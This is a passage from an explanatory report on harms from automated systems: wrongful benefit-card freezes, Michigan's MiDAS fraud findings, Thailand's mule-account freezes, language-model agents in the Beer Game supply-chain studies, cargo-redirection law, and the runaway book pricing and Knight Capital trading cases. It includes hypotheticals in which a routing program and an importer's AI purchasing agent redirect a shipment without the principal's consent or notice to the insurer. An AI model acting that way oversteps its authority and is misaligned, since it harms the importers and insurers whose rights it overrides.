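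The OCC has since ended its order. *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (Reg Report, 2026) lists it among three terminations announced in June 2026, and *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) confirms that it is the order on unemployment cards.

The CFPB's order should run until July 2027 unless the agency ends it earlier in writing, as it has done with many others. The three advocacy groups' list of orders that the agency has ended or changed, dated 13 July 2026, includes U.S. Bank's order on unemployment cards, which ended in September 2025, and a separate Bank of America order on mortgage data. The 2022 order on frozen benefits is not on the list, so it was probably still in force then, though the list may be incomplete because the groups claim only to have found "at least" 23 such orders. An order can also remain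 in force without much effect. The list includes a mortgage lender's order that the CFPB left in place but announced it would neither monitor nor enforce.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was both principal and deployer. It used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed benefits dishonestly. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that MiDAS began deciding fraud cases automatically in October 2013, and that the agency also used it to review six years of earlier claims. The disputed findings run to August 2015.

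A fraud finding triggered penalties as well as a demand for repayment. The state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions and had imposed large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that penalties could reach 400 per cent, so a worker accused of wrongly claiming $3,000 could owe a $12,000 penalty on top of the $3,000. The state then took part of people's wages and seized their tax refunds to collect the debt, whereas a freeze only blocks access to money temporarily.

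Some people learned of the accusation too late to answer it. According to David Vela's account, reported by Michigan Public (2022), the agency sent its notice to the wrong address and found against him by default when he didn't reply. It eventually claimed he owed more than $25,000.

Collection could continue even after officials agreed to reform the system. Jason Doss, a Ford worker, had lost a quarter of his pay for nearly two years, more than $14,000 in all, Bridge Michigan reports. The agency took another $196.36 the day after the state settled a federal lawsuit by promising sweeping changes to its fraud detection. It still said he owed nearly $70,000, most of it penalties. The agency had to find and cancel old deductions, as well as stop making new fraud findings, to end the harm.

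In August 2017, the state announced that it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 per cent, and said it would refund $20.8 million, according to WKAR (2017). The month before, it had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. InsuranceNewsNet reports that the state admitted an error rate of 93 per cent where no human had reviewed the findings. The two percentages cover different groups of cases, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many errors human reviewers prevented.

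The 70 per cent figure also shows why an agency should not treat silence as agreement. No one in the review had challenged the finding, so an official looking only at appeals might have counted all those cases as correct. People may stay silent because the letter never arrived, they don't understand the accusation, or they can't afford a lawyer.

The courts took much longer. Grant Bauserman and others sued in 2015 over what the Michigan Attorney General (2022) describes as the seizure of wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose first loss came on or after 9 March 2015, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. In July 2022, the same court ruled that falsely accused claimants could seek money from the state, MIRS reports in another article. The state agreed to a $20 million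 settlement that October. The settlement received preliminary court approval in January 2023, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), and final approval a year later.

Everyone who qualified for the settlement and filed a claim was to receive more than the state had seized from them. The agency had initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, but MIRS reports that only 8,205 qualified and 3,206 of them filed claims. Others received refunds through the state's review. Those who depended on the lawsuit were fully repaid almost nine years after it began.

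It is unclear whether MiDAS used machine learning. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, and the state's announcements call it an automated system, which could mean a set of rules or a trained model. The state admitted to the missing human check and the automatic fines, each of which would have been dangerous with either kind of system.

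### Thailand's suspected mule accounts

Criminals pass stolen money through mule accounts, which makes it harder to trace. Ngamkham (2025) notes in *DES urges calm amid lockouts* that the owners may not know how their accounts are being used. Thailand issued a second executive decree against technology crime in 2025, and Kaohoon International describes a joint effort by the digital ministry, the central bank, commercial banks and the anti-money-laundering office to suspend suspect transactions.

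In September 2025, the police and banks traced the money further. This affected accounts that had received transfers from a mule account, a central bank official explained in The Nation Thailand's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday to ease account freeze* (2025). The authorities flagged about 10,000 accounts a week on average that month, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* (2025).

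Officials described a simple rule based on where money had come from and did not mention machine learning. It is unclear how many suspensions the tracing triggered automatically and how many a bank employee or police officer decided individually. The Thai case is therefore weaker evidence about automation than the two American cases, but it shows what can happen when authorities apply a simple criterion to a whole payment system.

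Small traders were especially exposed because they receive money from so many strangers. As a hypothetical example, suppose one payment in 1,000 comes from a mule account. A market vendor who takes 200 payments a day then has an 18 per cent chance of receiving at least one such payment on any given day, and a 75 per cent chance over a week. Someone who receives two transfers a month has a 0.2 per cent chance over the month. The rule could therefore catch busy, honest traders even when the tracing was correct, because a vendor could receive money from a mule account through an ordinary sale.

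Thai PBS World reported complaints from small retailers who had received little or no warning and had no way to seek redress. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reported that the freezes had affected thousands of innocent people. Some vendors stopped accepting digital payments, and a photograph in The Phuket News' *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes* (2025) shows a "cash only" sign on a Bangkok stall.

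The digital ministry said that banks were suspending only the suspect sum, not the whole account, according to The Nation Thailand's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025). That would be much milder than a full freeze, but MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025) reports that some customers had negative balances, possibly because they had already spent the suspect money. If a trader received 500 baht, spent it on stock and had 100 baht left, a hold on the 500 would put her balance 400 baht below zero and stop her using the remaining 100, much as a freeze on the whole account would.

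The authorities responded within days. Banks had been taking three to seven days to release innocent people's money, and new guidelines cut this to between four hours and one working day, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Customers were to receive a text message or a notice in their banking app. The banks were also developing a system to release innocent accounts automatically, even if the owner had not complained. In the meantime, people could ring the anti-scam centre or the central bank on hotline numbers published in Thai Newsroom's *Merchants seen insisting on cash payment as account freezing spreads* (2025). These were promises made during a public outcry, and they don't establish how quickly customers got their money back. It is also unclear whether anyone was compensated for lost sales.

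The tracing had a legitimate purpose, which was to recover money for scam victims. The central bank warned that more accounts could be frozen as investigations widened, according to The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025). But people whose accounts were never frozen also changed their behaviour, a harm that a count of wrongly frozen accounts would leave out. In Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026), the central bank attributes that month's abnormal withdrawals to fear of the freezes.

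Thailand has since added more formal rules. The central bank's guidelines on digital fraud took effect on 17 December 2025, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins (2025). Tilleke & Gibbins also explains that, under separate rules due to apply from mid-August 2026, financial firms have seven days to carry out an order from the anti-money-laundering office to lift a freeze and transfer money to victims. The seven days start only once there is an order, so the deadline doesn't limit how long the preceding investigation can take.

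### What made the harm last

The three cases differ most in how people found out and how they could get their money back.

| | Bank of America | Michigan | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Three simple indicators | Automated decisions; use of machine learning unclear | Tracing rule; degree of automation unclear |
| Notice | In California, no mention of the freeze at first, then a late letter or none | Some notices went astray | Little or none, according to traders; messages promised later |
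| Route to release | In California, through EDD until March 2021 | Appeal, then a state review or a lawsuit | Bank or hotline |
| Time without money | Weeks or months | Years in some cases | Three to seven days, with a later target of one working day or less |
| Repayment | Disputed transfers, a lump sum and individual claims | Refunds, then a $20 million settlement | Release of funds; compensation unclear |

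None of these cases required sophisticated technology. A clerk with a list could have applied Bank of America's indicators or Thailand's tracing rule, though far more slowly. A more accurate model might have flagged fewer honest people, but calls to EDD would still have gone unanswered and Vela's notice would still have gone to the wrong address.

People who get no notice can't start correcting a mistake until later. The lack of notice did the most damage in Michigan, where the agency could treat a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. A prompt letter would have helped less in California, because cardholders who knew about the freeze still had to reach EDD. A useful notice has to state what happened, who made the decision and who can reverse it.

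Software can freeze accounts much faster than people can check them. Suppose 2,000 honest customers a week ask a bank to release their money, and its staff can handle 1,500 requests. The queue grows by 500 a week and reaches 10,000 after 20 weeks. Someone who joins it then will wait almost seven weeks, even if every reviewer works quickly and makes no mistakes. A bank can prevent this by hiring more reviewers, freezing fewer accounts or using a milder restriction that customers can lift themselves. If it sends customers to another organisation instead, they still have to wait, and the bank may stop noticing how long the queue is.

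Without an expiry date, a freeze or deduction continues until someone ends it. A California freeze lasted until the cardholder managed to prove her identity, and Michigan's deductions lasted until someone cancelled them. In both cases, if the institution did nothing, the honest person went on losing money or access to it. UK banks, by contrast, can delay a suspicious payment for at most four business days, which leaves it to the bank to act in time. Thailand's plan to release innocent accounts without a complaint would also put the work on institutions, although they would still have to identify which accounts were innocent. A freeze that expires by default avoids that step, but it could release a criminal's money when reviewers fall behind.

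## Automated orders and redirected shipments

A wrongful freeze mainly harms the person whose money it locks up. The harm from a mistaken order spreads further, because the supplier takes the order as a sign of customer demand and adjusts its own orders to match. This can happen even when every system acts within its authority. A shop's stock system may be authorized to order beer, and the wholesaler's system to order more from its own supplier, but together they can fill a warehouse with beer that no customer wanted.

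### How a small rise in demand becomes a glut

In what logistics researchers call the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as they pass from shops up to factories. An example with invented numbers shows how it starts. A shop buys beer from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory. Each aims to keep 12 cases in stock, and goods arrive two weeks after the order. For months, customers have bought 4 cases a week and every stage has ordered 4. From week 1 on, customers buy 8 cases a week.

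All four stages use the same ordering program. It orders as many cases as the stage's own customers asked for that week, plus enough to bring the stock back to 12. (To keep the arithmetic short, a stage that runs out borrows the missing cases from a competitor and returns them later.)

In week 1, the shop receives the 4 cases it ordered two weeks earlier and sells 8, which leaves 8 in stock. The program orders 8 to match sales and 4 to fill the gap, so 12 in all. In week 2, another 4 cases arrive and 8 are sold, and the stock falls to 4. The gap is now 8, so the program orders 16. But the 12 cases ordered in week 1 are already on the way, and 4 of them were meant to fill part of that gap. The program orders those 4 again because it counts only the cases on the shelf.

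| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory starts brewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 36 | 68 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 36 | 84 | 196 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 60 | 164 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wholesaler's program treats the shop's order of 16 cases as real demand, adds its own correction and orders 36. Two stages further up, the factory starts brewing 196 cases in a week when customers buy 8. Over the first three weeks it starts 428 cases, while customers buy 24. Then the deliveries catch up and the orders stop. By week 5 the factory holds 268 cases, enough to supply the shop's customers for 33 weeks.

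A program that counts goods on order avoids all this. Before the change, each stage had 12 cases in stock and 8 on the way, a total of 20. Suppose the program keeps that total at 20. In week 1, the shop has 8 cases in stock and 4 on the way, so it orders 8. It orders 8 in every later week too, and so does every stage above it. The shop's stock settles at 4 cases, and a manager who wants to return to 12 can place one extra order for 8.

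### Language-model agents in the Beer Game

Business schools teach this lesson with the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s. Four players run the shop, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and may not talk to one another. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language-model agents.

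Each week, an agent is given its stock level, its backlog of customer orders, its customer's latest order, and its own last order and delivery. It replies with the number of cases to order. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Orders take one week to reach the supplier and goods take two weeks to arrive. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

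The researchers compared the agents with student teams at Georgia Tech, which had more than 100 members in all. Over 20 weeks, the student teams' costs averaged $3,207. The best group of agents averaged $652, or 80 per cent less. These agents also saw the current week's customer demand and had a spending cap. Without the demand information or the cap, the same model, which the paper calls Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B in the detailed results, saved 77 per cent and GPT-5 mini saved 33 per cent. Costs with an older model, GPT-4o mini, were more than twice the students' costs.

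The 80 per cent figure depends heavily on a few student teams with very high costs. The paper lists results for 11 teams, leaving out one with costs of $208,920. Four of the 11 spent more than $4,700, while the median team spent $1,735. The best agents spent 62 per cent less than the median team, but GPT-5 mini on its default settings spent more, at $2,142. The best student team almost matched the best agents, spending $695.50.

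Long and colleagues then ran a 25-week version of the game 30 times with each of three models, changing nothing between runs. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation as a share of the average.

| Model on default settings | Average cost | Worst run | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

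Elsewhere the paper gives Llama 4's variation as 46 per cent, possibly for the shorter game. The table here uses 52 per cent because it matches the paper's standard deviation and average for the 25-week runs.

In 30 trials of the same task, GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average. A manager who tried the agent once or twice could easily miss this. If a retailer used the agent for 300 products and each product behaved like a separate run, about ten could be expected to do worse than the worst of the 30 trials.

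People also had bad runs. Among the few student teams that played for 25 weeks, one spent $14,755, and the researchers excluded another that spent almost $80,000. The figures therefore give more reason not to rely on an agent's average cost than to prefer people. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their costs are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

### The agent bullwhip

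The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders swing from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues add a measure of how much they differ between games that should be identical. Let *V*(*k*, *t*) be the variance, across repeated runs, of the order that stage *k* places in week *t*, with the stages numbered upwards from the shop. Their ratio is

*Ψ* = *V*(*k*, *t*) / *V*(*k* − 1, *t*).

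If *Ψ* is above 1, the stage's orders are less consistent than those of the stage below it. A matching ratio, *V*(*k*, *t* + 1) / *V*(*k*, *t*), shows whether a stage's orders become less consistent over time. The researchers call growing inconsistency, either from stage to stage or over time, the "agent bullwhip".

Suppose that in week 10 of five identical runs the wholesaler orders 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 cases, and the distributor orders 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Both average 8, so comparing averages would show no difference between them. But the variances are 0.4 and 8, so *Ψ* is 20.

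Across the 30 runs with Qwen, the shop's orders hardly differed, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. These differences grew over the weeks. The orders still diverged when the researchers held customer demand at 4 cases a week throughout, so the agents' own decisions must have been responsible.

A common remedy for erratic answers is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but the runs remained about as inconsistent as before. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

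Voting works well against random slips, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. In week 2 of the invented run, the shop should have ordered 8 cases but ordered 16. If 70 out of 100 answers ignore the goods already on order, 16 will win the vote. But a shared mistake alone would not make identical runs differ. Long and colleagues argue that the model has no stable ordering policy, so some disagreement remains after voting, and small early differences then leave the runs with different stocks and debts to respond to.

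They support this with a simplified mathematical model, in which each stage does count goods on order but adds a random error to every decision. The stage aims to have *θ* weeks of demand in stock or on the way, and it gives a weight *λ* to the latest order when it updates its forecast. The variance that comes from earlier errors then grows from one stage to the next by a factor of at least

*Γ* = 1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*² / (2 − *λ*).

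With *θ* = 3 and *λ* = 0.2, *Γ* is 2.6. If all four stages make errors of the same size, the variance of the factory's orders is at least about 28 times the shop's. A vote that halved the variance of the errors would halve the variance of orders at every stage, but it would not change the ratio between the factory's and the shop's.

In these experiments, telling the agents about goods on order brought little benefit and often made the swings worse. An agent can be shown the quantity on order and still fail to subtract it when placing a new order.

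### Spending caps and further training

Long and colleagues found that a hard budget helped more. Giving each agent a fixed sum that its orders could not exceed cut costs in the 20-week game by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 39 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4. The cap stops an agent that has run out of stock from placing a huge order and sending a false signal to the stages above it, though it doesn't improve the agent's reasoning.

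Qwen, which already ordered sensibly most of the time, saved only 3 per cent in the 20-week game. In the 25-week game, a limit of twice total customer demand cut its average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of its worst run by 45 per cent. Its variation fell from 26 to 12 per cent.

The researchers acknowledge that the size and timing of a cap matter. In the invented run, customers would buy 200 cases over 25 weeks, so a limit of twice that would let the factory brew 400. The factory would reach the limit in week 3, when the cap would cut its third batch from 164 cases to 136. Most of the glut would already exist by then, and the factory could brew nothing for the remaining 22 weeks. A weekly limit would act sooner, but it could also block a large order that customers needed.

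The researchers also trained Qwen further, using a form of reinforcement learning. The model played a group of games, and the researchers compared the costs and adjusted it to make decisions from lower-cost games more likely and those from higher-cost games less likely. During training, demand varied randomly around levels that changed from game to game. The final test used the Beer Game's usual jump in demand from 4 cases to 8.

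Training reduced the average cost from $1,585 to $952, the cost of the worst run from $2,847 to $1,353 and the variation from 26 to 13 per cent. No agent ordered 100 cases or more in any week, even without a cap. Because the trained model still chose its answers with some randomness, these results suggest that the earlier inconsistency came largely from a poor policy. The cap achieved about the same consistency, but at a higher average cost.

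Training worked only when one shared model learned from all four stages and a separate copy then ran each stage. When the researchers trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. This is a problem for real supply chains, where the four stages usually belong to different companies that may not want to share their costs.

### Steadier than people, but with the same mistake

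In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (April 2026), Jiang, Hong and colleagues found that agents' orders varied far less than people's, which seems at first to contradict the findings above. They ran every set-up 32 times, with each run lasting 20 weeks and customer demand varying at random between 0 and 8 cases. The average variance of orders was 39 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 8,434 and 1,148 for people at two American universities.

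As with the Georgia Tech teams, a few extreme players account for most of the gap. The median variance was 19 for DeepSeek-V3, 23 for GPT-4.1, and 20 and 31 for the two groups of people. The typical agent and the typical person were therefore quite close, and the agents differed mainly in avoiding the most extreme orders.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much each player's orders varied during a game, while Long and colleagues measured how much orders varied between identical games. An agent can therefore be steadier than most people within a game and still too inconsistent between games to run a warehouse without supervision.

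Jiang and colleagues found a bullwhip effect among the agents. Their statistical analysis shows that the agents gave too little weight to goods on order, the same mistake the program made in the invented run. When only one stage (the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory) got a stronger reasoning model, that stage's costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. A company that upgrades its purchasing agent may therefore save money while its trading partners pay more.

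The studies disagree about whether sharing information helps. When Jiang and colleagues let agents see stocks and unfilled orders elsewhere in the chain, DeepSeek-V3's median variance fell from 19 to 11, and the other models improved too. Long and colleagues found that similar data often made results worse. The two studies used different models and patterns of demand, so neither result is enough to decide what a particular company should share.

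The principal's instructions can also create swings in orders. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, told some agents to put safety of supply first, some to accept the risk of running out and others to balance the two costs. The cautious agents produced the strongest bullwhip effect because they ordered too much spare stock, and the balanced ones produced the weakest. A shopkeeper who gives an agent a prudent-sounding instruction such as "keep the shelves full" may therefore get the costliest behaviour.

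More human involvement might help, but the evidence is weak. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which decisions an agent may make from how independently it makes them. In 240 ten-week games, the researchers varied the instructions for one stage at a time, from leaving every decision to the user to letting the user only watch. Greater independence was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the shop, and the results for the other two stages were too noisy to interpret. The user in these games was a line of code that approved every request, so the study can't show whether a person who sometimes refused would have prevented bad orders.

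### When the stock count is wrong

Even a perfect ordering policy fails if the stock count is wrong. In September 2025, Starbucks announced an automated tool for counting milk, syrups and other supplies in its American coffee shops. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* that the company withdrew the tool after nine months. Reuters had reported in February, citing people at Starbucks, that the tool often miscounted or mislabelled items and missed bottles on the shelf.

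Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state, told Rogelberg that the errors affected deliveries and left shops short of products they needed. A count that is too high would cause such shortages, because the ordering system would register more stock than the shop had. He also said the tool became less accurate over time and staff had to rearrange their storerooms for it.

His account is one employee's. The company said it was moving to a single way of counting stock, and it passed on comments from other baristas who thought the tool had improved the process. The withdrawal is certain, but Starbucks has not published error rates, so the number of missed or unnecessary deliveries is unknown. If Addison is right, the ordering system was authorized to act as it did but relied on incorrect information.

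Much less evidence supports the story of an unnamed drinks maker that reportedly produced too many cans after a label change. The story comes from a CNBC article that Beam AI's *Silent Failure at Scale* dates to 1 March 2026. Perhaps a camera counted finished cans by their labels and did not recognise the new one, so the count stayed low and the system kept starting new batches, but this is a guess. Because the company is unnamed, outsiders cannot check what went wrong, what it cost, or whether the system could start production without a person's approval.

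The story is plausible because a system can have the wrong stock count without showing any sign of a fault. Digital Today's summary of the CNBC article cites Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft, who warned that small errors in autonomous systems can build up unnoticed over time. But a single anonymous report cannot establish how often this happens in factories.

### Who may redirect goods in transit

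Once goods are in transit, the person who arranged the transport may no longer be entitled to redirect them. The CMR, a 1956 convention, governs most international road haulage in Europe. Article 12 initially gives the sender the right of disposal, which allows the sender to stop the goods, change the place of delivery or name a different recipient. The right passes to the recipient, called the consignee, when the consignee receives the second copy of the consignment note, which records the contract, or claims the goods after they arrive. The sender can also write in the note that the consignee has the right from the start.

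Anyone who uses this right must produce the first copy of the note with the new instructions written on it and cover the carrier's extra costs. The instructions must not split the consignment, disrupt the carrier's normal work or harm other customers. A carrier that redirects goods without asking for the first copy is liable for any loss this causes.

This is a problem for software that sends instructions through a carrier's booking system, because a login shows that the program has permission to use the system but not that its principal still holds the right of disposal. A 2008 protocol to the CMR allows electronic consignment notes and requires the parties to agree on how someone can prove they are entitled to give instructions.

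The carrier has no general right to choose a new destination, so it could not redirect goods just because another depot is cheaper. If it becomes impossible to carry out the contract as agreed, Article 14 requires the carrier to ask whoever holds the right of disposal for instructions. The carrier may use its own judgement only if it can't get an answer in reasonable time and can still carry the goods in some other way.

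Who may change the destination of a sea shipment depends on the contract and on the bill of lading, the document that the carrier normally requires before it hands over the goods. A carrier will usually want all the original bills back before it agrees to a new port, because otherwise someone else could arrive at the old port with a valid claim. Many sea contracts fall under the Hague-Visby Rules, an international code on carriers' duties and liability, but the Rules don't settle who may change the destination.

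The Rules cover deviation, which is a departure from the agreed or usual route. Article IV allows a ship to deviate to save life or property, and also allows "any reasonable deviation". The leading English case, *Stag Line v Foscolo, Mango* (1932), arose under the same words in the earlier Hague Rules. A ship carrying coal from Swansea to Constantinople left its route to put ashore two engineers who had been testing fuel-saving equipment, and then hit a rock. The House of Lords held the deviation unreasonable. Lord Atkin asked what a prudent person in control of the voyage would have done, given the contract and the interests of everyone concerned. A routing program that minimises only the carrier's costs does not apply that test.

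### A container unloaded at the wrong port

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an autonomous system wrongly redirecting a shipment. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since companies settle many cargo disputes privately or in confidential arbitration. A hypothetical example can show what would follow from such an error.

A shipping line agrees to carry a container of coffee machines from Vietnam to Felixstowe for an importer in Birmingham. The ship calls at Rotterdam first. The line's routing program calculates that unloading the container there and sending it on by lorry and ferry would save the line €600. The program changes the unloading list without anyone asking the importer, and the terminal follows the new list.

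The program clearly had permission, because the terminal accepts the line's unloading lists. Whether the line had authority under the contract depends on the bill of lading. Many bills let the carrier use another route or transfer the goods to another vehicle, and a wide clause may cover the change. But courts tend to read such clauses narrowly when they would defeat the main purpose of the contract.

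If no clause applies, the line has broken its promise to carry the goods by sea to Felixstowe. If the machines are then damaged on the road, the line may find it harder to rely on its usual defences. In older English cases, a carrier that deviated without justification lost its contractual protection, though it is uncertain how much of that rule survives. National courts have also disagreed about whether the CMR applies to the road section of a longer journey, so the limit on compensation could be in dispute too.

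The container is now in the European Union but is bound for the United Kingdom. To send it on without the line or the importer paying EU import duty, someone has to place it under a customs transit procedure, with a guarantee for the duty. The program changed the unloading list but filed no declaration, so the container waits in Rotterdam for nine days. Storage costs €70 a day, or €630 in total, which is more than the €600 the line saved. If the line passes this charge on to the importer, its own records will still show the full saving.

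The importer's customs agent had prepared the paperwork for Felixstowe and must now change it for a ferry port. The importer may also have been counting on a lower tariff under a trade agreement with Vietnam. Such agreements commonly require goods to stay under customs supervision in any country they pass through, so the importer may need proof from the Dutch authorities that they did.

**Insurance.** Cargo policies often use the Institute Cargo Clauses, standard terms from the London market. Under the broadest version, cover generally continues during a deviation or a transfer to another vehicle, so the importer would probably still be insured if thieves took the machines in Rotterdam. But the clauses exclude losses caused by delay. If the machines arrive too late for a sale, the importer must bear the loss or try to recover it from the shipping line.

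Different rules apply if the importer's own AI purchasing agent redirects the container, perhaps to a cheaper warehouse in Rotterdam. Under the same clauses, an importer that changes the destination must promptly tell the insurer and agree new terms. If a theft happens before they agree, the importer is covered only if insurance for the new journey would have been available at a reasonable market price. An agent that instructs the carrier without notifying the insurer puts the cover at risk, even if the importer was entitled to move the goods.

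## Automated prices and trades

A mistaken order for beer takes days to fill a warehouse, which leaves some time to cancel it. But a wrong price can bind the seller as soon as a customer accepts it, and a computer can make thousands of share trades while a person reads an alert. Two cases that predate language models show how automated pricing and trading can get out of control. In one, two booksellers' programs kept raising their prices in response to each other, much as companies in a supply chain amplify each other's orders in the bullwhip effect. In the other, a broker's program kept trading because nothing compared its trades with customers' orders.

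### The $23 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Eisen recalls in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. He watched the two new copies over the following days and found that once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

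Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy. If someone ordered one, bordeebook would have to buy it from profnath and resell it, so it needed a price well above profnath's. It relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers.

Together, the two rules multiply bordeebook's price in every round by

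0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268429,

a rise of almost 27 per cent. If bordeebook starts at an illustrative $100, its price after *n* rounds is $100 × 1.268429ⁿ.

| Rounds | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 1 | $127 |
| 10 | about $1,080 |
| 20 | about $11,600 |
| 30 | about $125,000 |
| 40 | about $1.35 million |
| 50 | about $14.6 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

At one round a day, the price passes $23 million in less than eight weeks. The actual peak of $23,698,655.93 came on 18 April, after the equivalent of almost exactly ten rounds of increases from the first prices Eisen saw. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's price. At least bordeebook's rule was therefore still in place after the reset. If profnath had also kept its old rule, the price would have passed its previous peak after another 51 rounds.

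Eisen blames the lack of a "sanity check" on the prices. The check would have needed a figure from outside the loop, such as the book's cost, its last sale price or the $35.54 price of used copies. A rule that rejected any daily rise above 30 per cent would have allowed every increase. A fixed ceiling on either seller's price would have worked. With a ceiling of $200 on profnath's price, bordeebook's would have stopped at $254.12.

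The loop can also push prices down. If two sellers each undercut the other by 0.17 per cent once a day, a $100 book costs about $29 after a year, so a pricing program needs a minimum price as well. A price that is far too low is usually more dangerous than one that is far too high, because customers will buy at that price.

Neither bookseller's program exceeded its authority. Each seller had presumably chosen its rule, and an instruction to stay just below a rival doesn't cover the case where the rival's price is absurd. The damage was slight, since Eisen mentions no sale at these prices. He published the story on his blog on 22 April, according to *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (2011), by the bookseller Gregory. When programs trade at extreme prices, litigation can follow, as in the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*.

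### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the SEC's findings.

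The router could split a customer's order into smaller ones. To buy 1,000 shares 100 at a time, it had to count the shares as they arrived and stop at 1,000. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept buying past 1,000 shares if anything had switched it on.

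In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail investor program due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no marker on orders, called a flag, that had once activated that old function. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, where the flag still switched on Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

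Knight's staff could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, while the router was handling a different group of orders, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the people who received them generally did not review them.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders set off the old code. In about 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That is roughly 19,000 trades for each customer order, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

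One part of Knight's system had registered that the 212 orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router. Knight also did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison needs no judgement about whether a trade is wise, and it could have stopped the router soon after the customers' orders were filled.

The unmatched trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, which might have stopped further trades if Knight had connected it to a system that could block orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached more than 3,000 times that limit. Senior staff saw them growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

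The first repairs made things worse. In one attempt, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Undoing the latest change is a reasonable first response when a system fails, but here it caused flagged orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too. The router kept trading while staff looked for the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

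In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle charges that it broke the SEC's rule on brokers' access to the market, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

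Knight's router clearly exceeded its authority. Customers had asked for 212 orders, and nobody at Knight wanted the additional orders it sent. The exchanges accepted them because the router had permission to trade in Knight's name.

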